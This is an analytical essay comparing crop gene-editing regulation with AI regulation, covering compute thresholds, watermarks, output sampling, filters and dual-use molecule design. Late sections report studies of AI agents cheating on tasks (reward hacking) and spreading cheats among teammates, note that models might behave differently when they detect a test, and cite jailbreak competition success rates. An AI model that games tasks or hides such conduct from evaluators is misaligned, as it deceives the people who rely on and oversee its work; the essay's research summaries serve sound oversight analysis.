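Breeders had a reason to switch. *Regulatory approaches for genome edited agricultural plants in select countries and jurisdictions* (Entine, Felipe and colleagues, 2021) reports a survey in which plant breeders and regulatory experts estimated the time and cost of bringing an edited crop to market. They put it at 14 years and $24.5 million if regulators treat the crop as genetically engineered, and 5 years and $10.5 million if they treat it as conventional. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* (Vengadesen, Abdul Aziz and Jones, 2025) uses the same figures to argue for exemptions. Most of the people surveyed stand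 to gain from lighter rules, but the gap between the estimates is large.

It is less clear whether breeders switched methods to avoid the GMO rules. Burk offered no figures, and Wang and colleagues rely on one 2013 Bloomberg article about BASF's sales of mutant crops. Mutagenesis long predates the first European directive, so the presence of such crops in Europe does not show that breeders switched. *Product, not process!* cites BASF's Clearfield varieties, herbicide-tolerant crops that breeders obtained through mutagenesis, tissue culture or the selection of natural mutants. These varieties avoid the GMO rules, but that doesn't show that BASF developed them for that reason.

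In Canada, a herbicide-tolerant crop faces the same trait-based rule however the breeder made it. Entine and colleagues estimate that 85–90% of Canadian canola is genetically engineered for herbicide tolerance and that the rest was made tolerant through mutagenesis. Some companies sell mutant varieties there even though the rule gives them no advantage. Most growers choose the engineered varieties, which EU law prevents European farmers from planting, though the law's effect on companies' research is uncertain.

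The best evidence that breeders choose techniques with regulators in mind is a survey of nearly 100 Canadian breeders that Entine and colleagues describe. Two-thirds were using the editing tool CRISPR or planned to by 2021, and 90% gave an easier path to approval as a reason. That answer is odd because the technique doesn't affect whether a crop triggers regulation in Canada. A likely explanation is that most private breeding companies in Canada also operate in the United States, where many edited crops need no approval.

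A third of the same breeders said they had ended research projects after concluding that the new variety would count as a plant with novel traits. So a product trigger also changes developers' behaviour, but they respond by giving up the trait. Others leave, and Lubieniechi and colleagues report that research on genetically engineered crops in the EU fell by 90% between 2010 and 2016.

Burk's argument applies readily to compute thresholds, even though the evidence from farming is mixed. An AI developer can change a training method much faster than a breeder can produce a new variety. Wang and colleagues point to models that match the best available ones with far less computation. They also expect thresholds to miss low-compute systems that spread misinformation and to catch harmless ones that need a lot of computation, such as climate models. A company approaching a threshold could train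 a smaller model that uses more computation when it answers.

Burk suggested a remedy from patent law, the doctrine of equivalents, under which a competitor who replaces part of a patented invention with a known substitute still infringes. An AI law could similarly cover any model that performs as well as those above the compute threshold. Regulators would then have to test models, so the rule would depend on the product as well as the process. Burk also thought lawmakers could make use of companies' efforts to avoid regulation, as when restrictions on incandescent bulbs led manufacturers to develop better lighting. A legislature could write the exemptions in an AI law so that the easiest way to qualify is to build a safer system.

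### When a product shows no trace of its origin

Laboratories can usually identify an older GM crop because it contains DNA from a species it could not have crossed with. Gene editing may leave no such DNA. If a breeder has changed one nucleotide, a laboratory that knows where to look can find the change, but it cannot tell whether the change came from an editing tool, a chemical or natural mutation. The European Network of GMO Laboratories stressed in 2023 that no analytical method can distinguish plants with identical DNA by how they were produced. The European Parliament and Council cited the network's report in explaining why the older GMO laws were hard to enforce.

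Ely and colleagues agree that this makes process-based rules difficult to monitor. It may also trouble seed companies, which might be unable to prove that a competitor is selling their edited varieties without permission.

Regulators enforce many rules that they cannot check by examining the product. *Processes for regulating genetically modified and gene edited plants* (Caradus, 2023) describes seed certification, which depends partly on how growers have multiplied and grown the seed. Officials can check this with records and field inspections. The new EU regulation similarly requires the label "NGT-1" on seeds and bars organic farmers from using them. No laboratory could catch a breeder who described an edited plant as a natural mutant, so compliance depends on honest declarations and records. This can work with a small number of professional breeders, but it works much less well with imports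 from countries that keep no such records.

AI text creates a similar problem, since a person could type any sentence that a model can generate. A short message may contain no evidence of who or what wrote it. Wang and colleagues cite research that found people were also poorly equipped to detect cloned voices and could not tell AI-generated faces from real ones.

Unlike a one-nucleotide edit, a long text can carry a hidden statistical mark, or watermark, if the provider adds one. For example, a secret rule could assign half of the possible tokens at each step to a favoured group, and the provider could adjust the draw so that 70% of the tokens in its chatbot's answers come from that group, compared with about 50% in ordinary text. A 200-token answer would then contain around 140 favoured tokens, a count that an unmarked text of that length would reach by chance less than once in 100 million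 times. A ten-token sentence would contain about seven, but an unmarked sentence would reach that count about 17% of the time, so the mark proves little about short texts. Users can also weaken the mark by rewording the answer, and someone running an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, can leave it out.

How much it matters that AI use can be hidden depends on what triggers the law. A duty to label AI-generated text is hard to enforce against individual users because the regulator must first establish that AI generated the text. A ban on fake sexual images of real people avoids this problem if it covers every such image, however someone made it. A rule for companies that offer chatbots to the public also avoids it, since the regulator can see the service.

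A compute threshold has a similar weakness. Someone who has a model's weights can count them but cannot tell from them how much text the developer used in training. A model with one trillion weights would stay below a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP after training on 10 trillion tokens and exceed it after 20 trillion, but its size would be the same either way. The regulator would have to rely on records from the developer or the data centre.

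### Control, consent and labelling

Some people wanted process-based rules for biotechnology mainly for reasons other than toxicity or weeds. In 1995 Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and politics, compared regulation in three countries. According to a summary by Ely and colleagues, US regulators saw the risks of biotechnology mainly as physical risks to health and the environment. Britain's process-based approach also covered wider social risks, and Germany's approach, which Jasanoff called programme-based, covered political risks as well.

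Jasanoff's chapter *Product, process, or programme* describes regulation as "a kind of social contract" that sets the terms on which state and society accept a technology. *In the democracies of DNA* (Jasanoff, 2005) later observed that once the question was how to control biotechnology, governments presented it as one more small step in a long history of making nature more productive. A government that chooses to regulate by product is partly deciding that nothing fundamental has changed, and if that is right, it has no special reason to ask the public whether it wants the technology.

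In *Reboot the debate on genetic engineering*, Kuzma, who co-directs a centre on genetic engineering and society, argues that people who take sides over whether to regulate products or processes are really expressing views about how much regulation they want. Kuzma concludes that they should say so openly, and that nobody should treat product-based regulation as the only scientific option.

*Scientific mistakes from the agri-food biotech critics* argues that product-based rules can be as strict as a government likes, and the Canadian breeders who abandoned their projects support this. But the argument does not address consent. Zetterberg and Edvardsson Björnberg record the complaint that regulators accept only scientific arguments as legitimate and give the public little chance to take part in approvals.

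Surveys suggest that many people care about the process itself. In one that Caradus cites, 37% of young Italian consumers disagreed that GM foods are safe, while 57% agreed that they are unnatural. Another asked people about an apple that scientists had modified to brown less, using genes from the same or a closely related species. In France 42% said they would boycott it, compared with 19% in the United States. These attitudes can change. Caradus reports that concern in Europe about GM ingredients fell from 63% in 2005 to 27% in 2019. Still, a safety test can't settle whether people who want to avoid the apple should be able to, whereas a label lets them avoid it.

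This lesson applies almost fully to AI. A patient who receives correct advice may still want to know that no clinician wrote it. A novelist may object that a company trained a model on her books even if the model never reproduces a line of them. Wang and colleagues think it likely that developers violated EU data protection law if they trained on the personal data of EU residents. Regulators could check every answer such a model gives and find nothing wrong. Wang and colleagues also describe how a handful of large developers influence who else can build and sell AI products, a concern about control that has little to do with output quality.

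Arguments of this kind can justify labels, consent requirements or limits on market power without evidence that AI outputs are more dangerous than human ones, but they can't justify presenting those rules as safety measures. Telling the patient with the headache that a chatbot wrote the advice might make them more cautious, but it wouldn't correct the advice.

### Screening the product for novelty

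A regulator that ignores how products are made needs another way to decide which ones to examine closely. In *Toward product-based regulation of crops*, Gould, Amasino and colleagues (2022) propose using new molecular methods to characterise crops and foods in detail, however they were produced. They accept that it made some sense in the 1980s to single out genetic engineering, but they consider the distinction no longer scientifically defensible. A regulator could, for example, measure thousands of genes, proteins and other substances in a new potato, compare them with the range found in potatoes people already eat, and ask for toxicity tests only if something fell outside that range.

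Deciding how different a trait must be to count as novel is difficult. Canada has regulated novel traits for three decades, yet descriptions of its test still vary. Entine and colleagues say that a trait counts as novel when it is 25–30% higher or lower than in the conventional variety, whereas Caradus puts the figure at about 20%. A grain with 22% more of some nutrient would therefore need approval by Caradus's figure but not by Entine and colleagues'. The conventional variety used for comparison also changes over time. Nearly all the canola that Canadian farmers plant now tolerates a herbicide, so Entine and colleagues ask whether another tolerant variety is novel.

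Novelty is a nearly useless warning sign for AI text. A model can produce so many versions of a long answer that almost every one is new, and nearly all of them are harmless. Weapon instructions that a chatbot copies from an old manual are dangerous but not new. A filter therefore has to detect dangerous content directly, which requires someone to first define what is dangerous.

The proposal fits models better. A regulator could compare each new model with earlier ones and examine it more closely if it had new capabilities. Like Canada's, this would be a product trigger, and it would avoid the main weakness of a compute threshold. But it would require good measurements, which are harder to get for a model than for a crop.

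Wang and colleagues compare general-purpose models with tools that have one job. To test a hiring tool, an evaluator can set aside past cases with known outcomes and count how many the tool gets right. The target is clear, the range of inputs is limited, and another evaluator can repeat the test. Evaluators usually test general-purpose models with benchmarks, which are sets of multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions meant to represent an ability such as reasoning. The scores are often a poor guide to how the models perform in real work. A benchmark usually measures a stand-in for what could hurt someone, whereas a scientist who measures a toxin in a potato measures the hazard directly.

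### Where the comparison breaks down

Crop regulators can approve a variety once because it stays much the same. According to Caradus, a breeder seeking legal protection for a new variety must show that it is distinct from others, uniform across plants, and stable from one generation to the next. A chatbot would not meet the uniformity requirement, since it can give different answers to the same question. A model's uses also change, and Wang and colleagues stress that each use brings its own risks. The company can also alter the system prompt or connect a new tool without changing the model's weights.

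One reason to monitor crops after approval too is that weeds become resistant to the herbicide farmers spray on a tolerant crop. The EU also limits its initial consents to ten years. But a regulator can learn a good deal about next year's harvest from a field trial, and may learn little from testing a chatbot in January about how it will answer a particular user in June. Anyone who wants to regulate AI by its products therefore has to plan for continual checks, either on the outputs as they appear or on the system whenever its provider changes it.

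Another difference is that an AI company gives its customers the generator itself, whereas a seed company uses its breeding technique in a laboratory and sells farmers only the seeds. Millions of customers use the AI generator every day to produce things that nobody has examined. If the weights are public, users can also retrain the model, which Wang and colleagues note they can do without knowing how the developer built it. Genome editing is becoming cheap enough for small firms and public breeders, as Ely and colleagues observe, but even they have to grow and multiply a plant before many people can eat it.

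Neither difference arises when a company uses AI to design a crop, because the tool stays with the company and the regulator examines one plant. That is why the BASF authors can easily defend existing law, but their reasoning gives little support for leaving chatbots unregulated.

A chatbot is easier to regulate than a crop in one respect. Pollen and seed can carry an engineered gene into fields where nobody planted it, so a mistaken approval may be impossible to undo. A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it for every user at once or switch it off, as OpenAI did for users in Italy in 2023. That weakens the case for requiring approval in advance when harm builds up slowly enough for someone to notice. That reasoning does not apply to open-weight models, which resemble crops in that the developer cannot recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

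## When is it enough to check the outputs?

Regulators in other industries have had to choose between checking what a firm produces and controlling how the firm works. Their experience suggests that output checks are enough when a harm is recognisable in the output, someone can catch it in time, the damage is reversible, and victims can trace it to someone who can pay. Output checks do worst with harms that are both rare and severe. Chatbots produce so many answers that there could still be many failures even if a very large sample contains none.

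### Results, methods or management

A government can tell a firm what result to achieve, what method to use, or how to manage its risks. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, call these approaches performance-based, technology-based and management-based regulation. For example, a performance standard might limit the amount of a hazardous chemical in a factory's air. A technology standard might require a particular ventilation system. A management-based rule would require the firm to study how its workers could be exposed to the chemical and write a plan to prevent exposure.

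One argument is that the best type of regulation depends on how easily the government can measure results, and on whether firms work in similar ways with technology that changes slowly.

| | Firms are alike and change slowly | Firms differ or change quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Results are cheap to measure | Performance or technology standard | Performance standard |
| Results are costly to measure | Technology standard | Management-based rule |

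Where measurement is cheap, performance standards have a clear advantage because each firm can look for the least expensive way to comply. This is also the best argument for regulating only the outputs of AI systems.

The results Coglianese and Lazer mean are a firm's effects on society, such as pollution or injuries. A regulator can sometimes measure a stand-in for these effects. For example, it can calculate a power station's carbon dioxide emissions from the fuel the station burns, without a detector in the chimney. An AI output is also a stand-in. When a chatbot tells someone with a bleed around the brain to lie down in a dark room, the harm is the delay in treatment. A checker can predict that harm from the advice only if they also know the person's symptoms.

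In *Regulating Multifunctionality*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) apply the theory to general-purpose models. They think performance standards can work for a tool with one well-defined job, even if a general-purpose model runs inside it. A restaurant might use such a model to take orders and pass them to the kitchen, and that job is easy to test. If the restaurant then lets the model answer questions about allergens, a mistake could be life-threatening, and the original test would not cover those answers.

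In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) give the example of an AI-assisted car brake, which could face the same test as any other brake. They consider the worrying outputs of general-purpose systems too numerous, too hard to define or too difficult for an outside regulator to monitor. They would still allow a few specific output rules, such as a law requiring a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when a user asks for instructions for self-harm. For everything else, they recommend management-based rules that would require companies to look for possible harms, test for them, act on what they find and keep records for auditors.

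That recommendation depends partly on how much AI companies differ. A few firms train the most capable models, using broadly similar methods, so a technology standard is more realistic for them than for the many businesses that adapt those models. But the methods change quickly, which counts against technology standards in Coglianese and Lazer's theory even when firms are alike.

Under management-based rules, a regulator that can't measure results will also find it hard to tell whether a company's plan is any good. Some laws don't even require firms to follow their plans. Massachusetts, for instance, only required heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less. *Leashes, not guardrails* cites studies that found less foodborne illness and less toxic air pollution after governments introduced planning requirements, but warns that such results are never guaranteed. Researchers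 could eventually measure those illnesses and that pollution, but nobody has an equivalent measure for some of the harms people fear from AI.

### Four conditions for relying on output checks

A government can also wait until a firm causes harm and then make it pay. In 1984 the economist Steven Shavell compared this approach, known as liability, with safety regulation and identified four considerations. Two usually favour liability, because firms often know more about their risks than regulators do and courts deal only with cases in which someone was harmed. The other two favour regulation, because a firm may be unable to pay for all the harm it causes or may never be sued.

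Combining Shavell's reasoning with the problem of measurement gives four conditions under which a regulator can rely on checking outputs.

Checking the outputs can be enough when the harm is recognisable in them, which depends on who is checking and what else they can see. Coglianese and Crum expect an accomplished lawyer to notice when a chatbot has invented a court case, but not a prisoner arguing his own case. A filter that reads only the chatbot's answer could not detect when "lie down in a dark room" is bad advice, because it is reasonable advice for a migraine. Other harms, such as bias against a group of job applicants, may not show in any single output.

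Checking outputs is enough only if there is time to catch a harmful one before it does damage. A provider can hold back an answer for a second while a filter scans it, but human reviewers take much longer. There is even less time with an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by using tools, because it may delete a file or send a payment before anyone reads its report.

**The damage is reversible.** A website can take down a false restaurant review and publish a correction. A court can award money to the family of a patient who died, but cannot undo the death.

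**One condition is that victims can trace the harm to someone who can pay.** Tracing it may be hard because several firms and the user may have contributed, and Coglianese and Crum expect claimants to have trouble proving what caused their injury. Even when the responsible company is known, it may have too little money to cover the damage. Suppose a company with assets of $50 million has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage. The expected damage is $10 million a year, but the company can lose only what it owns, so its expected loss is $50,000. It has no financial reason to spend $1 million on a precaution that would remove the risk, even though the precaution would spare society $10 million in expected damage.

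A regulator doesn't always need all four. If a filter reliably stops harmful answers, reversibility and liability matter only for the ones it misses.

In *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2024) want liability to be the main way of regulating AI. They argue that companies liable for harmful results would have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them. A rule about outputs can therefore change a system without a regulator specifying how. They would often make the developer and the business offering the service jointly liable for continuously updated systems such as chatbots, since the business may be unable to correct the model.

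Kretschmer and colleagues' own criticism of human oversight exposes a limit to this argument. They point out that some outcomes a company most needs to avoid are so rare that reviewers will struggle to find them even in a representative sample, and that people may react too slowly to prevent the harm. The prospect of a lawsuit gives a company reason to look for such failures, but it doesn't make them easier to find. They also accept that society may want to prohibit some AI systems in advance.

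### Why drug and food regulators looked beyond the finished product

Testing a vial of an injectable drug for bacteria uses up the vial, so a manufacturer can test only a sample. If 1% of the vials in a large batch are contaminated, a manufacturer that tests 20 will find no contamination about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82). To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are contaminated, the manufacturer would have to test about 300 and find them all clean.

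The FDA expects drug manufacturers to validate their production processes. Before selling a drug, a company has to show that its process consistently produces what it should. For a drug sterilised by heat, it might measure the temperature at the coolest point of the steriliser over several runs, then keep monitoring the temperature in normal production. The FDA issued general guidance on process validation in 1987. Since 1962, US law has also treated a drug as adulterated if its maker did not follow good manufacturing practice, even when nothing is wrong with the drug itself.

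Control over production began earlier for biologics, medicines such as vaccines that are made from living things. In 1901 thirteen children in St Louis died of tetanus after doctors gave them a diphtheria treatment made from the blood of an infected horse. Congress responded in 1902 by requiring manufacturers to hold a licence and admit inspectors. For much of the twentieth century, a company needed one licence for the biologic and another for the establishment making it, because small changes in how the company grew or purified a biologic could alter it in ways that the available tests might miss. The FDA merged the two licences in the late 1990s, but applicants must still show that their facilities meet its standards.

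In 1955 Cutter Laboratories released batches of polio vaccine that had passed the required tests but contained live virus. About 200 people were left paralysed and ten died. Clumps of debris had protected some of the virus from the chemical meant to kill it, and the tests used too little vaccine to reliably detect small amounts of live virus.

US meat inspectors had a similar problem. Coglianese and Lazer describe how they traditionally looked at carcasses and smelled them, a method known as "poke and sniff". It was a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 USDA began requiring meat and poultry processors to use Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP), a system in which the company identifies where contamination could occur and controls those points. A chicken processor might choose the oven as one point, set a minimum temperature for the meat, decide how often to measure it, and specify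 what happens to a batch that falls short. Inspectors can examine the plan and the records.

Regulators also kept the output checks. Inspectors can still take samples, and a processor that ships contaminated food breaks the rules even if its plan looked adequate.

AI outputs are easier to check than drug vials in one respect, because reading an answer doesn't use it up, and a filter can read every answer before the user sees it. But a drug manufacturer knows what temperature kills bacteria and can measure it, while AI developers can't measure anything inside a model that would guarantee safe medical advice. The sterilisation precedent gives good reasons to examine how an AI system is built and run, but it doesn't show that doing so will provide as much assurance as validating a steriliser.

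### How many outputs a regulator would have to check

Suppose a regulator draws n answers at random from a chatbot and finds no dangerous ones. If the true failure rate is p, and each answer fails independently, the chance of such a clean sample is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at the usual 95% confidence level is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If a random sample of n answers contains no dangerous ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A clean sample of 1,000 answers therefore shows only that the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. A service that produces 100 million answers a day could still be giving as many as 300,000 dangerous ones.

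To bring the upper limit down to one in a million, the regulator would need about 3 million clean answers. At one minute per answer, a clinician would need 50,000 hours to check them, or about 25 years of full-time work. A single failure in the sample would raise the requirement to roughly 4.7 million answers. Even at a rate of one in a million, the service would give 100 dangerous answers a day.

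Whether 100 failures a day is acceptable depends on the harm they cause. If the failures are recipes with too much salt, 3 million clean answers are enough for the regulator, but they are not enough if each failure could kill someone.

### What a filter catches, misses and wrongly blocks

A provider can avoid sampling by running an automatic filter on every answer. Suppose one answer in 100,000 is harmful, and the filter catches 99% of harmful answers while wrongly flagging 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of 100 million answers in a day:

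| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 harmful answers | 990 | 10 |
| 99,999,000 harmless answers | about 100,000 | about 99.9 million |

Only about one flagged answer in 100 is harmful, even though the filter seems very accurate. Harmless answers are so much more common than harmful ones that a small error rate among them produces most of the flags.

The provider could ask people to review the flagged answers. At a minute each, that would take about 210 reviewers working eight-hour days, and users would have to wait. It could instead block everything the filter flags, which would deny a harmless answer to about 100,000 people a day. That may be reasonable if it stops weapon instructions, but not if many of those people were asking about medical emergencies.

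A second filter can reduce the false alarms. If it examines only the flagged answers, catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, about 940 harmful and 1,000 harmless answers remain blocked. But the number of harmful answers that reach users rises from 10 to about 60. The calculation assumes that the two filters' errors are independent, which is unlikely if one company trained both on similar examples.

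### When the test does not resemble real use

These figures hold only if the answers in the test resemble the answers people will get. A disease outbreak or a new app built on the same model can change what people ask, and a sample goes out of date whenever the provider changes the system. The sample would also be unrepresentative if the model behaved differently when it detected a test.

People who want a harmful answer cause a further problem because they can keep rewording the request until something works. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup launched in December 2026, includes results from a competition held the month before, in which participants tried to get 24 models to break their rules. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for the most resistant model to 11.4% for the least. If every attempt had the same independent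 chance of success, 100 attempts would break the most resistant model about 26% of the time, and 10 attempts would break the least resistant one about 70% of the time. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their later attempts may well succeed more often.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

Developers have tried to get more information from small tests. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that safety tests typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models they tested.

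An ordinary test records whether the model gave a bad answer to each query. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability of a bad answer. If a model answers a question about a headache safely 999 times out of 1,000, it will almost certainly pass an ordinary test on that question. Small probabilities add up across a large service. If 100,000 people each ask a question with a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance that at least one person gets such an answer is about 63%.

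Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest failure probabilities. Jones and colleagues found that these probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases. If Q(n) is the failure probability that only one query in n reaches or exceeds, then for large n

−log Q(n) ≈ C · n⁻ᵏ

where C and k are constants that the researchers estimate from the ten riskiest queries in a small test.

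Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of producing a dangerous answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. The negative base-10 logarithm of that probability falls from 6 to 4, or by a third, when the number of queries grows tenfold. If each further tenfold increase also cuts it by a third, the probability will be about 1 in 460 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and about 1 in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who saw no dangerous answers in initial testing could therefore predict that some users would probably get them.

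When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, they underestimated the risk of the worst query about a third of the time, which could give a developer false confidence.

A forecast accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for deciding whether to investigate further, but that margin is wide for a legal limit. A forecast of 100 dangerous answers a day could mean 10 or 1,000. The experiments covered deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the test. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested this. They assume that test queries come from the same mix as real ones, and they acknowledge that attackers may adapt and users may find new applications.

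The method needs more access than an ordinary output check. In most of the experiments, the researchers calculated the probabilities from the model's scores for each token. Where they couldn't, they had to generate at least 100 answers to every query. A regulator with only a collection of past answers would need the provider's cooperation or a way to query the system many times.

### Why a failure rate belongs to the system

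An inspector can establish from a single output that an agent cheated on a particular task, but has to run the same system many times to learn how often it cheats.

Gray Swan did this for cheating, also known as reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to appear successful without doing the job properly. For each model, it measured the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports a rate of 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

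The agents faced the same scenarios, so the differences between them come largely from the systems. A customer with one piece of work from each could easily miss these differences, because even the worst model cheated in at most a third of its runs, and a successful cheat can look like finished work. Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Someone who checked only the amount of free space would have missed the problem.

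Gray Swan measured these rates by observing what the agents did, without examining the models' weights. A regulator could do the same and then require the provider to lower them. This requirement would apply to the system, based on evidence from its outputs and actions.

Such a regulator would need to see more than the finished work. The UK's AI Security Institute looked for cheating in its tests by having a language model read the full record of agents' reasoning and actions. It treats its results as lower bounds because this monitor may miss some cases. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute also warns that the harm could grow even if the rate of cheating stays constant, since more capable models may find cheats that do more damage and are harder to detect.

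A rate measured in one setting may not hold in another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents, some of which could see their teammates' work. Among agents that rarely cheated when working alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Testing an agent alone would have greatly underestimated how often it cheats in a team.

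Even after an AI reviewer rejected work that involved cheating, 34% of the agents that saw that work still cheated. A company that relied on output checks would have to keep rejected work away from its other agents, which means changing how the system shares information.

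## What does the generation of dual-use molecules show?

Rules that rely on checking outputs are particularly hard to apply to AI systems that design molecules. A reviewer can compare a chatbot's medical advice with accepted practice, but has less evidence for judging the design of a new molecule, because nobody has made the molecule yet and its effects are only predicted. Many molecules are also dual-use, meaning that people can use them to help or to harm. For example, chemists developed nitrogen mustards as weapons, and in the 1940s doctors began treating cancer with one of them.

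### The 2022 experiment

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals to speak at an arms control conference. The small American company uses machine learning to look for new medicines, and the organisers wanted to hear how someone could misuse such software. The company's researchers had never considered the question. Sean Ekins, who runs the company, recounts this and what happened next in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos and Cédric Invernizzi.

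The company's software proposes molecules and predicts what each would do in the body. It normally favours molecules likely to act on a disease and marks down those likely to be toxic. For the conference, the researchers made it favour predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours, on the company's own server, it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the score they had set. These included new molecules as well as the nerve agent VX and many other known chemical weapons, although the training data had not contained these nerve agents. Nobody made any of the molecules, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), so nobody could have tested them.

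According to the chart caption in the original paper, "many" of the molecules were predicted to be more toxic than VX. Other accounts have overstated this result. Lu and Lewis, in *Governance strategies for biological AI*, write that the software discovered over 40,000 molecules more toxic than the most toxic known agents. That can't be right, because the 40,000 included VX and other known agents. The mistake may have begun with the original paper's main text, which loosely describes the new molecules as a group as more toxic than known agents. Both the caption and the main text rely on a model's estimate of the lethal dose in animals.

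The researchers withheld technical details from the paper, and the journal's editor and reviewers removed more. The team later briefed the White House's science office, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. In slides for later talks, Ekins credits the paper with getting people to discuss dual use but asks whether it should have been published.

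### What a rule could have caught

A rule on outputs could have required the company to compare each design with a list of known chemical weapons, which would have identified VX but none of the new molecules.

The rule could instead have set a limit on predicted toxicity. This would have caught the new molecules too, but drug companies routinely predict toxicity to avoid it. If 1,000 laboratories each generated 100,000 designs a month and 1% of the designs exceeded the limit, the regulator would receive a million reports a month, nearly all of them about ordinary research.

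A ban on using AI to design weapons would not have applied to this work, because the researchers meant to warn arms control experts. It would apply to someone with worse intentions, but a regulator would struggle to find that person. The provider of an online chatbot can see what users ask for, but Collaborations Pharmaceuticals ran its own software on its own server, so no outsider needed to see the designs.

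A rule on the system might have helped earlier by requiring the company to work out how someone could misuse its generator, limit who could change what it selects for, and keep records of each run. The researchers wrote that they had been naive about misuse, so having to consider it might have made them more careful. But a malicious developer would ignore the rule, and the researchers noted that similar open-source software was readily available. A law aimed at companies that spend $1 billion a year on AI would not have covered this company.

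### Schedules and the general purpose criterion

Governments faced the problem of unlisted poisons long before AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals with it by combining lists of chemicals with a test of their intended purpose.

The test of purpose, known as the general purpose criterion, is part of the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical counts as a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research and protection against chemical weapons. The treaty defines toxic chemicals by the harm they can do to people or animals, "regardless of their origin or of their method of production". In the language of the crop debate, this is a product-based rule, so it covers a nerve agent whether software or a chemist designed it.

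The criterion covers chemicals on none of the treaty's lists, such as chlorine, which water companies use to disinfect drinking water. International investigators concluded that the Syrian air force had dropped chlorine on towns during the civil war. Those attacks broke the treaty even though owning chlorine is legal.

The lists, called schedules, determine what governments must declare and what inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with little or no peaceful use, and a country may hold no more than one tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk but have some commercial uses, and schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in large quantities.

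*Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective* (Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues, 2022) mentions assassinations alongside the Syrian war as recent uses of chemical weapons. In March 2018, attackers in Salisbury, England, poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, with a Novichok, one of a group of nerve agents Soviet chemists developed from the 1970s. The general purpose criterion already made this illegal, but Novichoks were on none of the schedules, even though a Russian chemist had revealed the programme in the early 1990s. In November 2019, the treaty's members added several groups of nerve agents, including Novichoks, to schedule 1. The change took effect in June 2020 and was the first addition to the schedules since the treaty opened for signature in 1993.

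The schedules took more than 20 years to list chemicals that experts already knew about, so they could not include a compound that a generator had just proposed.

Legislators can close part of this gap by listing whole families of chemicals. *The risk of developing more potent fentanyl analogs* reports that the United States has controlled fentanyl-related drugs as a class since 2018, with some success in curbing new versions, though critics worry about the effect on legitimate research. Legislators still have to define a class by its resemblance to something known. A generator may propose molecules outside a narrow definition, but a broad one restricts useful medicines.

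The general purpose criterion has no such gap, but an inspector can't apply it to a design alone. A nitrogen mustard has the same structure in a hospital pharmacy as in a weapons programme. The inspector can get better evidence by checking the treaty's condition about types and quantities, because a hospital needs very little nitrogen mustard and someone who orders a hundred kilograms will have to explain why. This evidence appears when people buy, make or store a chemical.

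The instructions someone gives an AI system can also be evidence of their purpose. In the 2022 experiment, the instruction to favour toxicity revealed much more about purpose than any single molecule did. A regulator who saw only a few of the designs might have taken them for rejects from a search for medicines. To learn what the user had asked for, the regulator would have needed access to the system or its records.

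### What biological design tools can do

*Towards Responsible Governance of Biological Design Tools* (Moulange, Alexanian and colleagues, 2023) describes biological design tools as systems trained on biological data that can help design proteins or other biological agents. Some of these tools predict the shape of a protein, as AlphaFold does, and others propose proteins that don't exist in nature. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* (2026) points out that a model that can design antibodies against influenza could also help someone make a virus more dangerous.

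Outputs are harder to check here than for chatbots. Lu and Lewis explain that evaluators can assess a chatbot's answer by reading it, but need laboratory experiments to fully assess a biological design. An experiment to find out whether a design is dangerous could itself create something dangerous. A regulator who just required developers to test what their tools produce might therefore increase the risk, so evaluators have to rely on safer substitutes.

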